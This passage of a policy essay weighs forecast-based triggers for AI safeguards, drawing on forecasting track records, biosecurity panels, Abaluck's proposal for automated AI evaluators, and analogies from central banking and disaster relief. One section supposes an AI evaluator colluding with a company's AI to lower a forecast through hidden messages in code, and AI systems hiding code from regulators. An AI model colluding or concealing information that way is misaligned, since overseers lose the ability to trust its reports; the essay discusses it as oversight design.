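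Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general produce correct forecasts in this situation. One of their solutions penalises only the squared gap between the forecast r and the true probability p, (r − p)², and not the unavoidable uncertainty, p(1 − p). This gap has to be estimated, which can be done with two independent trials of the same event. If their outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) averages exactly (r − p)². A developer could get two outcomes by repeating a small pilot run, but would not train its largest model twice.

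In most cases, a forecast would only partly change the outcome. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of crossing a threshold if nobody reacts to the forecast, and each ten points in the published forecast lead the developer to take precautions that cut the chance by five points. A published forecast of 40% would then be correct, but a forecast of 42.5% would get the best expected Brier score, because it makes the outcome slightly more predictable. The error here is small, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found errors above 5–10% in many of their simulations. They also showed that when a forecast's influence is limited, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the correct one for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with more than two outcomes. This is a reason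 to ask whether a model will cross a particular threshold rather than which of five risk levels it will reach.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise shows that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't, in a model that includes audits. Another approach is for the decision maker to sometimes choose at random, so that every conditional forecast has a chance of being tested. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) argues that people often cannot commit to choosing bad options at random, and a regulator could hardly waive safeguards that way. The paper instead proposes that several forecasters compete. If each forecaster's reward is its own score minus a rival's, it gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easily predicted outcome, because the rival's score improves too. For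 AI developers, this would require a rival forecaster with enough access to the company's data to make a serious forecast of its own.

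## Forecasts from independent experts, panels and models

A rule could use a forecast from people who won't have to pay for the safeguards instead of the developer's own. Outsiders have been publishing numerical predictions about AI since 2021, so they have a much longer record than developers do. Most of them had no incentive to predict that dangerous abilities would arrive late, but they usually did.

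### Five years of underestimates

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest in which professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, predicted progress on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*).

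That score came from one model, Minerva, and became public on the last day of the forecast period. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they had also given a score like 50% almost no chance. On MMLU, a test of many school and university subjects, models scored 68% against a forecast of 57.1%, which was also far out in the tail of the forecast distribution. For a trigger with a 4% cutoff, underestimating the tail is a worse error than getting the central forecast wrong.

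Paying for better forecasters didn't help much. Steinhardt spent about $2,500 on a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. The group gave roughly a 25% chance of scores above 50.3% by 2026, and models reached that level four years early. Progress was slower than forecast only on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately altered pictures, and that resistance is closer to a safeguard than to a dangerous ability.

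The next round of forecasts did better. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the 2023 results fell well within the ranges he and the Metaculus crowd had forecast, although Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again. He also judged that AI experts in another tournament had done better than its superforecasters, people chosen for their record of predicting events of all kinds. That tournament asked about 2024, so he could compare its forecasts only with newer forecasts, not with actual results.

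Superforecasters have not caught up since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Some of the misses were very large:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
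| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

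Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The most accurate group therefore also had a financial interest in the companies, which complicates the case for replacing company forecasts with independent ones. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

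Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%. People can correct both mistakes, and he thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected them.

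Forecasters who follow AI closely have done much better. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them followers of one AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. In early 2025, their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents with later timelines were about as accurate as the others, so following AI closely may have mattered more than expecting fast progress.

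Events have already overtaken one forecast from the most recent large panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

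The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. At a steady growth rate, the median forecast implied that models would reach 3 hours in late November. If a rule had required a company to start building safeguards six months before that point, the company would have started in late May, about two weeks after METR found that a model had already passed 3 hours.

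### The biological-risk study

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked forecasters about a danger rather than a test score. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news report on WISH Pittsburgh.

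Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting experiments. For that scenario, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original estimate, and the generalists gave similar answers.

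The median participant did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test models against virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Models had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, giving strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats.

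With a 12-month lead time and a 50% cutoff, a forecast trigger based on this panel would have had a company start building safeguards in about 2030, five years after models crossed the threshold. A regulator who asks a panel this question should first have the best current models take the test, because the panel may not know how close they already are and testing takes little effort compared with the consequences of a five-year error.

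The panel's conditional answers are more useful for triggers than its dates, because experts can estimate how much more dangerous the world would be if AI matched virologists without knowing when it will. Participants also considered a scenario in which AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

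The two measures remove 0.85 percentage points of yearly risk, which prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. If a regulator values a life at $10 million, that benefit is worth $8.5 billion a year, and the cutoff formula implies that $200 million of safeguards would be worth building if the probability of a crossing is above about 2.4%. This overstates the benefit of an AI company's safeguards, since part of it comes from screening DNA orders, which the company doesn't control.

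The experts' disagreement matters more than that adjustment. In a later survey about a similar outbreak, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If the benefit of safeguards scales with that baseline, spending $200 million would never be worthwhile at the low figure, and the cutoff would be about 0.7% at the high one. Reporting only the median would hide most of this disagreement.

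### When the experts expected too much

That later survey came with a laboratory trial, and this time the forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the AI models of summer 2025, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the share who would complete all three tasks:

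| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not have detected a small benefit from AI. But it rules out anything close to the virologists' forecast. The median forecast was that 27% of novices would succeed with AI, so a trigger set at 20% would have raised a false alarm.

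Superforecasters were the least accurate group on benchmark scores and the most accurate here, although the groups in this survey were small. A habit of expecting little change would explain both results and would also fit their accurate GDP forecasts. A regulator therefore has to choose a panel that suits the question. People who follow AI closely seem best at predicting benchmark scores, while sceptical generalists may be better at predicting how those scores will translate into laboratory results. Virologists know how hard the work is, but they apparently overestimated how many beginners could do it even without AI.

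After learning the trial's results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. Asking a panel about possible results in advance is useful because it settles how people should react before anyone has a stake in the outcome.

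### Abaluck's automated evaluators

Panels are slow, and they see only what companies publish. Abaluck's proposal of June 2026 tries to fix both problems by using AI systems as forecasters. It would work like this:

1. A government agency, or a contractor working for one, builds several forecasting systems on top of different companies' best models. These are the evaluators.
2. Each evaluator can read, but not change, every leading company's code, training runs and research notes.
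3. Each one independently forecasts the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming that the company carries on as planned. It also forecasts more frequent events, which show whether it is any good.
4. A rule fixed beforehand combines the disaster forecasts into one headline figure on a dashboard.
5. If the figure passes a set level, the company must pause further frontier development while people carry out an extensive audit.
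6. The company may resume once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

Forecasts over several horizons are useful because some safeguards take longer to put in place than others. Suppose the forecast chance of a biological disaster is 0.2% within six months and 1% within twelve. Most of the risk then falls in the second half of the year, and a company that starts now on filters that take six months to build can still prevent it. If the six-month figure were 0.8%, the filters would arrive too late for most of the risk, and a pause would make more sense. The proposal goes straight to a pause, but a regulator could use the same dashboard to require less disruptive steps first.

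Abaluck doesn't want anyone to rely on the evaluators until they have proved themselves. They would first have to show that inside information lets them beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the scores of unreleased models. They would then forecast events closer to disaster, such as how much a new model can speed up the training of an older one. (Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program about 52 times faster, compared with about four times for a skilled person.)

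### Whether AI systems forecast well enough

To show that this is realistic, Abaluck used ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems predict real events. Its most recent human forecasts were from July 2024, so Abaluck compared them with the models of 2025 and 2026 by way of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had both taken part in six rounds in between. GPT-4.1's Brier score was better by a fairly steady 0.015, which put the two periods on a common scale. Abaluck picked a model for each round using only its earlier results, because picking the best model after the event would reward luck.

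By this measure, the best models had improved significantly since 2024 and were about as good as the median member of the public, but still behind superforecasters. A few weeks later, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the start-up Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

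Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone in 2024 with little chance to update, although they do better in teams. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the newer systems might be copying too. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price it was given. This result doesn't favour humans, but a regulator estimating the chance that an unreleased model will cause a disaster would have no market price to copy.

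AI systems have since also done well in live competition. In August, they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). By November, Alexander considered it settled that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

Abaluck's evaluators would face two kinds of question on which AI systems do worse. The first is conditional forecasts, which include every disaster forecast in the proposal. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the models had since improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. The second is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated every year. In the summer of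 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

Access to AI developers' internal records might fix much of this second weakness. Outside forecasters in 2022 could not know how good GPT-4 would be, but one participant in the contests that Steinhardt reviewed withdrew from the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's score many months before the public. An evaluator reading OpenAI's files would have seen it too. But access wouldn't solve the problem that disasters are rare. An evaluator that predicts release dates perfectly could still make forecasts of biological attacks that are ten times too high or too low.

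### Secrecy, collusion and hidden information

An evaluator built on Claude that could read all of OpenAI's code might help Anthropic copy it. To prevent this, Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection, where they would output only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. This would protect trade secrets but make the forecasts hard to contest. A company that had to stop work because a forecast rose from 0.9% to 1.1% would want to see the reasoning, and so would a court. The secrecy would also make it very hard to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify their probabilities in public.

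An AI evaluator might also collude with the company's AI system, which might not want the regulator to interrupt its work and could offer the evaluator something in return for a low forecast. The evaluator will read code and notes, many of them written by AI systems, so a message could reach it without any person noticing. Abaluck proposes using evaluators from several sources, keeping companies from learning which ones, and having any sign of communication trigger an alert and harsh consequences. Using several evaluators also helps with ordinary errors, though less than it might seem, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

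Companies could also hide information. The proposal includes regular audits of what the evaluators receive, large civil penalties, loss of permission to train models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. These measures would probably deter a company from deleting files, but they would do less to stop researchers from switching to phone calls to discuss worrying results because they know a regulator reads their notes. Models might also hide code. Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent this, so evaluators should allow for it in their forecasts.

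### Panels, markets and embedded evaluators

| | Access | Independence | Speed | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Public information | Good, though some members work in the industry | Weeks or months | Low, but the organiser picks the members and questions |
| Prediction market | Public information, plus whatever insiders trade on | Anyone can trade, including the developer | Minutes | High if few people trade |
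| Automated evaluators | Code, training runs and notes | The regulator runs them, but on companies' models | Continuous | Companies or their models may hide things |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR | Internal data and interviews with staff | The company grants the access and can redact the report | Weeks | They may need the company's goodwill for the next visit |

Prediction markets are quick, but using them to trigger costly safeguards gives developers a reason to manipulate them. A developer that could avoid $200 million of spending by pushing the price from 5% to 3% would be willing to lose $1 million on the bet. In a large market, other traders would take the money and push the price back. In a small one, they might assume that the developer was trading on inside knowledge, since it usually has some. Abaluck suggests that companies also run internal markets, giving staff money that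 they have to trade with. That would bring in inside knowledge, but the traders would own shares in the company that would have to pay for the safeguards.

All of these forecasters need a question with a definite answer. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write one about whether companies would break their safety commitments, which was difficult because many of the commitments were vague. Anthropic, for example, had promised security that would make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely", without saying how unlikely or in whose opinion.

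Even with a good question, forecasters are limited if they lack access to information from inside AI companies. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. In November, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues all expected the change in 2027. That single number, which METR could publish only because Anthropic allowed it, had moved the forecasts of some of the most experienced AI forecasters by more than a year.

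This suggests dividing the work. Embedded evaluators could confirm the facts, such as pilot-run results and the planned amount of post-training, and pass them in confidence to a panel independent of the company, which would estimate the probability. The panel would be slower than an automated system, but a training run takes months to plan, so a forecast that takes three weeks is fast enough.

### What governments learned from budget forecasts

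Governments have long faced a similar problem with budget forecasts, because a high forecast of growth and tax revenue lets them spend more or put off cuts. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, the agencies expected faster growth and healthier budgets than their countries got. The bias was larger in booms, and larger in forecasts made three years ahead than in those made one year ahead.

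Over-optimism was even worse in eurozone countries, which had to keep their deficits within European limits. A government close to the limit could meet it on paper by forecasting more growth. The German banks did much the same with their default estimates. Both cases imply that developers could forecast less honestly once a rule depended on their forecasts, so their current forecasts are a poor guide to how they would behave under a forecast trigger.

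Frankel's exception was Chile, which since the early 2000s has based spending on the revenue it would collect if the economy were at its trend level and copper, its main export, were selling at its long-run price. The finance ministry gets its estimates of the trend and the long-run price from two panels of independent experts. When copper prices soared in the mid-2000s, the copper panel did not assume that they would stay high. The government saved much of the extra money and was able to spend more in the recession of 2008–09.

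The Chilean panels supply only the two budget numbers that a government would be most tempted to exaggerate, and elected politicians still choose the target. An AI rule could similarly have an outside panel set the allowance for post-training, which can by itself determine whether a trigger fires. The company would still run the pilots and do the calculation.

Copper is easier to forecast than AI because it has more than a century of prices that anyone can see without a company's permission. An AI panel would also start with a record of underestimating progress. A regulator could correct for that by widening the panel's range in line with its past errors or by raising its central forecast, much as bank supervisors raise capital requirements for banks that underestimate their losses. Appointing the panel years before its forecasts trigger safeguards would also help, since forecasters did better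 on the MATH benchmark in the second year, after seeing how wrong they were in the first.

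## Forecast triggers in monetary policy, disaster relief and public health

Central banks, relief agencies and health departments often have to choose between acting on a forecast and waiting for the event, and some have tried both. Their records cover how accurate the forecasts were and what happened after a trigger was met, including who paid and how people reacted to false alarms.

### Interest rates and inflation two years ahead

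A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down, but most of the effect takes a year or two to arrive. A bank that waits until inflation is high will have to put up with it for some time, whatever it does next. Svensson (1997), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, worked out what follows for a bank that wants to keep inflation at a target. Because today's interest rate affects inflation only after a lag, the bank should choose the rate at which

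E[π(t + L)] = π*

where π(t + L) is inflation at the end of the lag L, E is its expected value given what the bank knows at time t, and π* is the target.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a central bank has a 2% inflation target and that each point it adds to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point two years later. Inflation is 2% today, but the bank expects it to reach 3.5% in two years if it does nothing. It should raise rates by three points now, while a rule based on current inflation would leave them unchanged. A bank that also wants to protect jobs can bring the forecast back to 2% more gradually.

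A central bank forecasts inflation as far ahead as its policy takes to work, as in the lead-time rule for safeguards. But it scales its response to the forecast. A forecast of 2.2% inflation would lead to a small rise in interest rates, so nobody has to argue about whether the forecast has passed a cutoff.

Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, names the Bank of England, Sweden's Riksbank, Norges Bank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand as the clearest examples of forecast targeting. These banks make and publish their own forecasts, and public discussion of the forecasts is an important part of the approach.

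### When the Federal Reserve stopped acting early

In August 2020, the US Federal Reserve moved away from raising rates on forecasts of inflation. Inflation had stayed below the 2% target for years after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, according to Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's monetary policy framework review* (2024). Raising rates in anticipation of inflation looked like a mistake if the inflation never came. *Challenges Around the Federal Reserve's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation* (English and Sack, 2024) describes the two main changes. The Fed would aim for inflation that averaged 2% over time, which meant letting it run higher after a low period. It would also respond only to shortfalls from maximum employment, so very low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates.

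In September 2020, the Fed added that it expected to keep rates near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. These conditions depended mostly on observed results. The Fed did not raise rates until March 2022, when unemployment was below 4% and core inflation (which excludes food and energy) was above 5%, as Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* notes.

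Economists disagree about how much the new framework was to blame. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, conclude that it contributed, because the Fed had designed it for an economy with too little inflation. Ellen Meade (2023) agrees that the Fed was slow to change its language about inflation, but disputes much of their interpretation of the framework's changes on employment.

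In *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, Romer and Romer (2024) examined the Fed's documents and found that the two explicit changes had little effect. They attributed the delay to two subtler changes, a move away from pre-emptive action and, more importantly, a broader idea of what maximum employment required. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) studied interest rates instead, and their results suggest that the averaging rule contributed to the delay. The Fed responded to current inflation before 2020 and seems to have responded to average inflation afterwards, which in a standard model delays the response to a large surge in demand. But the period after 2020 contains only one surge, so the estimates can't easily separate the effect of the averaging rule from other reasons for waiting, such as a belief that inflation would soon fade.

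Central banks that acted on forecasts raised rates at most six months before the Fed, which suggests that the Fed's rule did not cause most of the delay. Of the four that Woodford names, Norges Bank first raised rates in September 2021, New Zealand's central bank in October and the Bank of England in December. The Riksbank waited until April 2022, a month after the Fed.

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts were wrong. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* says the Bank initially assumed the spike in inflation was temporary, probably because it relied too heavily on people continuing to expect low inflation. It also seriously underestimated the effect of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Acting on forecasts does not lead to an earlier response if they predict that nothing will happen.

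The Fed revised its framework in August 2025. In remarks quoted by the reporter Michael Derby, its chair, Jerome Powell, said it had returned to flexible inflation targeting and dropped the "makeup" strategy of letting inflation run high after a low period. The Fed also removed the word "shortfalls", and Employ America (2025) reports that Powell cited communication problems. Powell said the word had never been meant to rule out pre-emptive action. Employ America had wanted to keep it, arguing that the emphasis on jobs had been instrumental in the fast recovery from the 2020 recession. Its concern for jobs is fair, since a bank that raises rates on a false alarm puts people out of work.

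The Fed now has room to act early again, but no rule specifies what forecast would make it do so. The papers prepared for the review include one on the staff's inflation forecast errors since 2019 (Reeve, 2025). This is sensible, because a central bank should know how accurate its forecasts are before it relies on them more.

The Bank of England took a similar step in 2023, when it asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. The resulting review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), made 12 recommendations on the Bank's data and models, its use of forecasts in decisions, and its communication. One was to publish alternative scenarios, so that the public could see what the Bank would do if its main forecast turned out wrong. The review did not advise the Bank to stop acting on forecasts. *Forecasting for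 monetary policy* (2025) finds that, despite the large errors of recent years, the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, so the Bank could not have used a much better one.

AI forecasts can fail in the same way, because new training methods can break a trend as the pandemic and the energy crisis did. When this happens, central banks can raise rates by a quarter of a point and look again a few weeks later, while a partly built secure data centre is of no use to an AI company. Central banks also don't make more money when their forecast is low, whereas an AI company can.

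### Cash before the flood

Relief agencies have traditionally waited for a disaster to begin before responding. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, report that about 88% of humanitarian funding arrived only after a disaster had begun. Early warnings came for 11 months before the 2011 famine in Somalia, but for several of those months the appeal for money was only 47% funded. Within two months of the declaration of famine, funding exceeded the original request, but by then the situation had worsened so much that the agencies nearly doubled their request.

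Donors dislike paying to prepare for a disaster that may not happen, and officials who act on a warning get the blame if it proves wrong. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed that agencies agree beforehand on the forecast probability that triggers action, the actions to take, the people responsible for them, and a fund that pays out automatically. The Red Cross began pilots in Uganda, with €100,000 set aside, and in Togo, with €50,000.

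The United Nations tried a bigger version on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan for the pilot, set two triggers, both measured at the Bahadurabad gauging station:

| | Readiness | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A global flood model, 10 days ahead | The Bangladeshi government's flood model, 5 days ahead |
| Condition | More than a 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days | Water level forecast to pass 0.85 metres above the official danger level |
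| What follows | Agencies check lists of recipients and move supplies | Agencies send cash, animal feed, storage drums and health kits |
| Date it fired in 2020 | 4 July | 11 July |

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund set aside $5.34 million. The World Food Programme would get $4.25 million of this, mostly to send vulnerable households about $53 each. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day. If the activation trigger had not fired by 31 October, the agencies would have returned any money they had not spent on preparation.

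Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains why the flood trigger was set at 0.85 metres above the danger level. Families have to leave when water covers the floor of the house, at about one metre above the danger level. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the trigger by 15 centimetres. An AI company that sets its alert below a capability threshold leaves the same kind of margin, but the river forecasters had measured the size of their errors.

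The designers also tested both triggers on river records going back to 1987. In 1988 and 2019, the readiness condition was met and the activation condition followed. In 1995, 2003 and 2004, the readiness alarm would have been false. In 2013, 2016 and 2017, the water passed the activation level without a readiness alarm. So the 10-day forecast was right in two of its five alarms and missed three of the five floods. That record could hardly justify an expensive action, but getting ready cost little, and the plan released the money on the five-day forecast even without the earlier alarm.

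The readiness trigger fired on a Saturday afternoon, eight days after the UN approved the plan. The fund made its allocation within four hours, the fastest in its history. On 11 July, the government's model predicted that the river would pass the activation level on 15 July. The river passed it on 14 July and stayed above it for six and a half days. Hassan reports that more than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening. In the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived about 100 days after the peak.

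### What the early cash achieved

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared households that got the cash with others on the same lists that missed out because they had no active account with the World Food Programme's mobile-money provider. The transfer was worth about two weeks' food. Recipients were 11% more likely to evacuate family members and 23% more likely to evacuate livestock. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and the adults reported higher life satisfaction, though it was still very low. The study found no clear effect on adults' diets or on borrowing.

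The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. Among households without the cash, 29% said that an adult had gone a whole day without eating, and recipients were 62% less likely to say so. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), put the reduction at 36%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Nobody assigned the cash at random, and families who keep a payment account active may differ from those who don't. Pople and colleagues found few differences apart from a small one in schooling, but had no data on income or wealth. The study also compares early cash with no cash, whereas the case for a forecast trigger requires comparing early cash with the same amount later. Evacuating a cow is only useful before the flood, so some of the benefit must come from the timing, but the study can't show how much.

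The UN has kept the scheme. In July 2024, the triggers were met again and aid went out four days before the flood. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024* (2024) says this covered more people than any other action taken ahead of a fast-moving hazard.

### Acting in vain

The Red Cross calls a response to a false alarm "acting in vain" and plans for it. The German Red Cross's *Together We Stand* says that officials who follow the agreed procedure will face no blame if the disaster doesn't come, and that the system will use disruptive actions such as evacuation only when the probability of disaster is high.

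Coughlan de Perez and colleagues give a test for when an action is worth its false alarms. It resembles the cutoff formula for safeguards, with an extra term for the damage that a false alarm does. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting prevents, and F the extra cost of having acted in vain, such as returning supplies to the warehouse or losing people's trust. If R is the share of alarms that a disaster follows, the action is worthwhile when

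R > (C + F) / (L + F)

They illustrate the alarm share with a British pilot of rainfall alerts, in which flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, so R was 25%. Suppose that responding to an advisory costs £1 million and prevents £5 million of damage if flooding follows. If false alarms cost nothing extra, responding is worthwhile when R is above 20%, and responding to all 36 advisories costs £36 million and prevents £45 million of damage. If each false alarm costs another £0.5 million, the cutoff rises to 27%. The 27 false alarms then raise the total cost to £49.5 million, which is more than the damage prevented. So a fairly small false-alarm cost can reverse the decision.

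Emergency responders in Britain seem to have thought the extra cost was large. They said that if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct, they could do little more than raise awareness. The alerts also had no fund or agreed procedure behind them. Although 86% of responders found the alerts useful, only 59% took any action when they received one.

American tornado warnings provide the best evidence on how false alarms affect trust. The National Weather Service issues the warnings, and people decide for themselves whether to take shelter. In 2008, 75% of the warnings were false alarms, according to a student paper by Barnes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with very different false-alarm rates. Allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people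 where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which means fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Kevin Simmons saw merit in this. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the study didn't measure, and other researchers had looked for a false-alarm effect and found little.

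The 4% cutoff in the earlier AI example allows 24 false alarms for every correct one, which is far worse than the tornado record. The comparison is imperfect because a company can't ignore a legal duty the way a resident can ignore a siren. But after repeated false alarms, lawmakers can repeal the duty, and staff can stop taking it seriously. During the El Niño of 1997–98, farmers in southern Africa planted less because of a drought forecast and were angry when the drought didn't come. Many of them had mistaken a raised probability for a definite prediction.

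Bangladesh had a way to avoid this problem. When the readiness trigger fired, the World Food Programme phoned households to check their names and account details and told them that they might get a payment in future, but not that a flood was coming. If the alarm had been false, few people would have known. The inexpensive early steps in a staged AI rule, such as designing harder tests, would attract just as little notice.

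### Pandemic money that waited for deaths

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after money was slow to reach West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Investors bought high-interest bonds and would lose some of their money to poor countries if a pandemic met certain conditions. These triggers were observed rather than forecast, since the facility released funds only once an outbreak had caused a set number of cases and deaths in a set number of countries (Bretton Woods Project, *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response*, 2020).

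The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The facility's seven conditions were not all met until 31 March, and the modelling company that checked them informed the steering body on 17 April, according to Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux*. The facility paid out $195.84 million, all of which had reached the countries by 30 September (World Bank, 2020). Investors had already received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020). The Bank dropped its plan for a second version.

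The conditions were strict because people who stand to lose money when a trigger fires want conditions that nobody can manipulate, and counts of deaths are harder to dispute than forecasts. But the conditions delayed the payout, and the facility paid nothing in earlier outbreaks that didn't meet the criteria. Meenan defends parts of the design in *The future of pandemic financing*, noting that the payout was larger than the public money put in. Clarke (2020), in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, wanted the Bank to improve the facility instead of abandoning it.

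A forecast trigger would have removed only the two months of delay spent waiting for observed cases and deaths. Another six months went to reporting, allocating and transferring the money. If the trigger had fired on 30 January and those steps had taken as long as they did, the last money would have arrived at the end of July. The Bangladesh fund had shortened this later delay by approving each agency's project before the monsoon.

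### Austin's hospital thresholds

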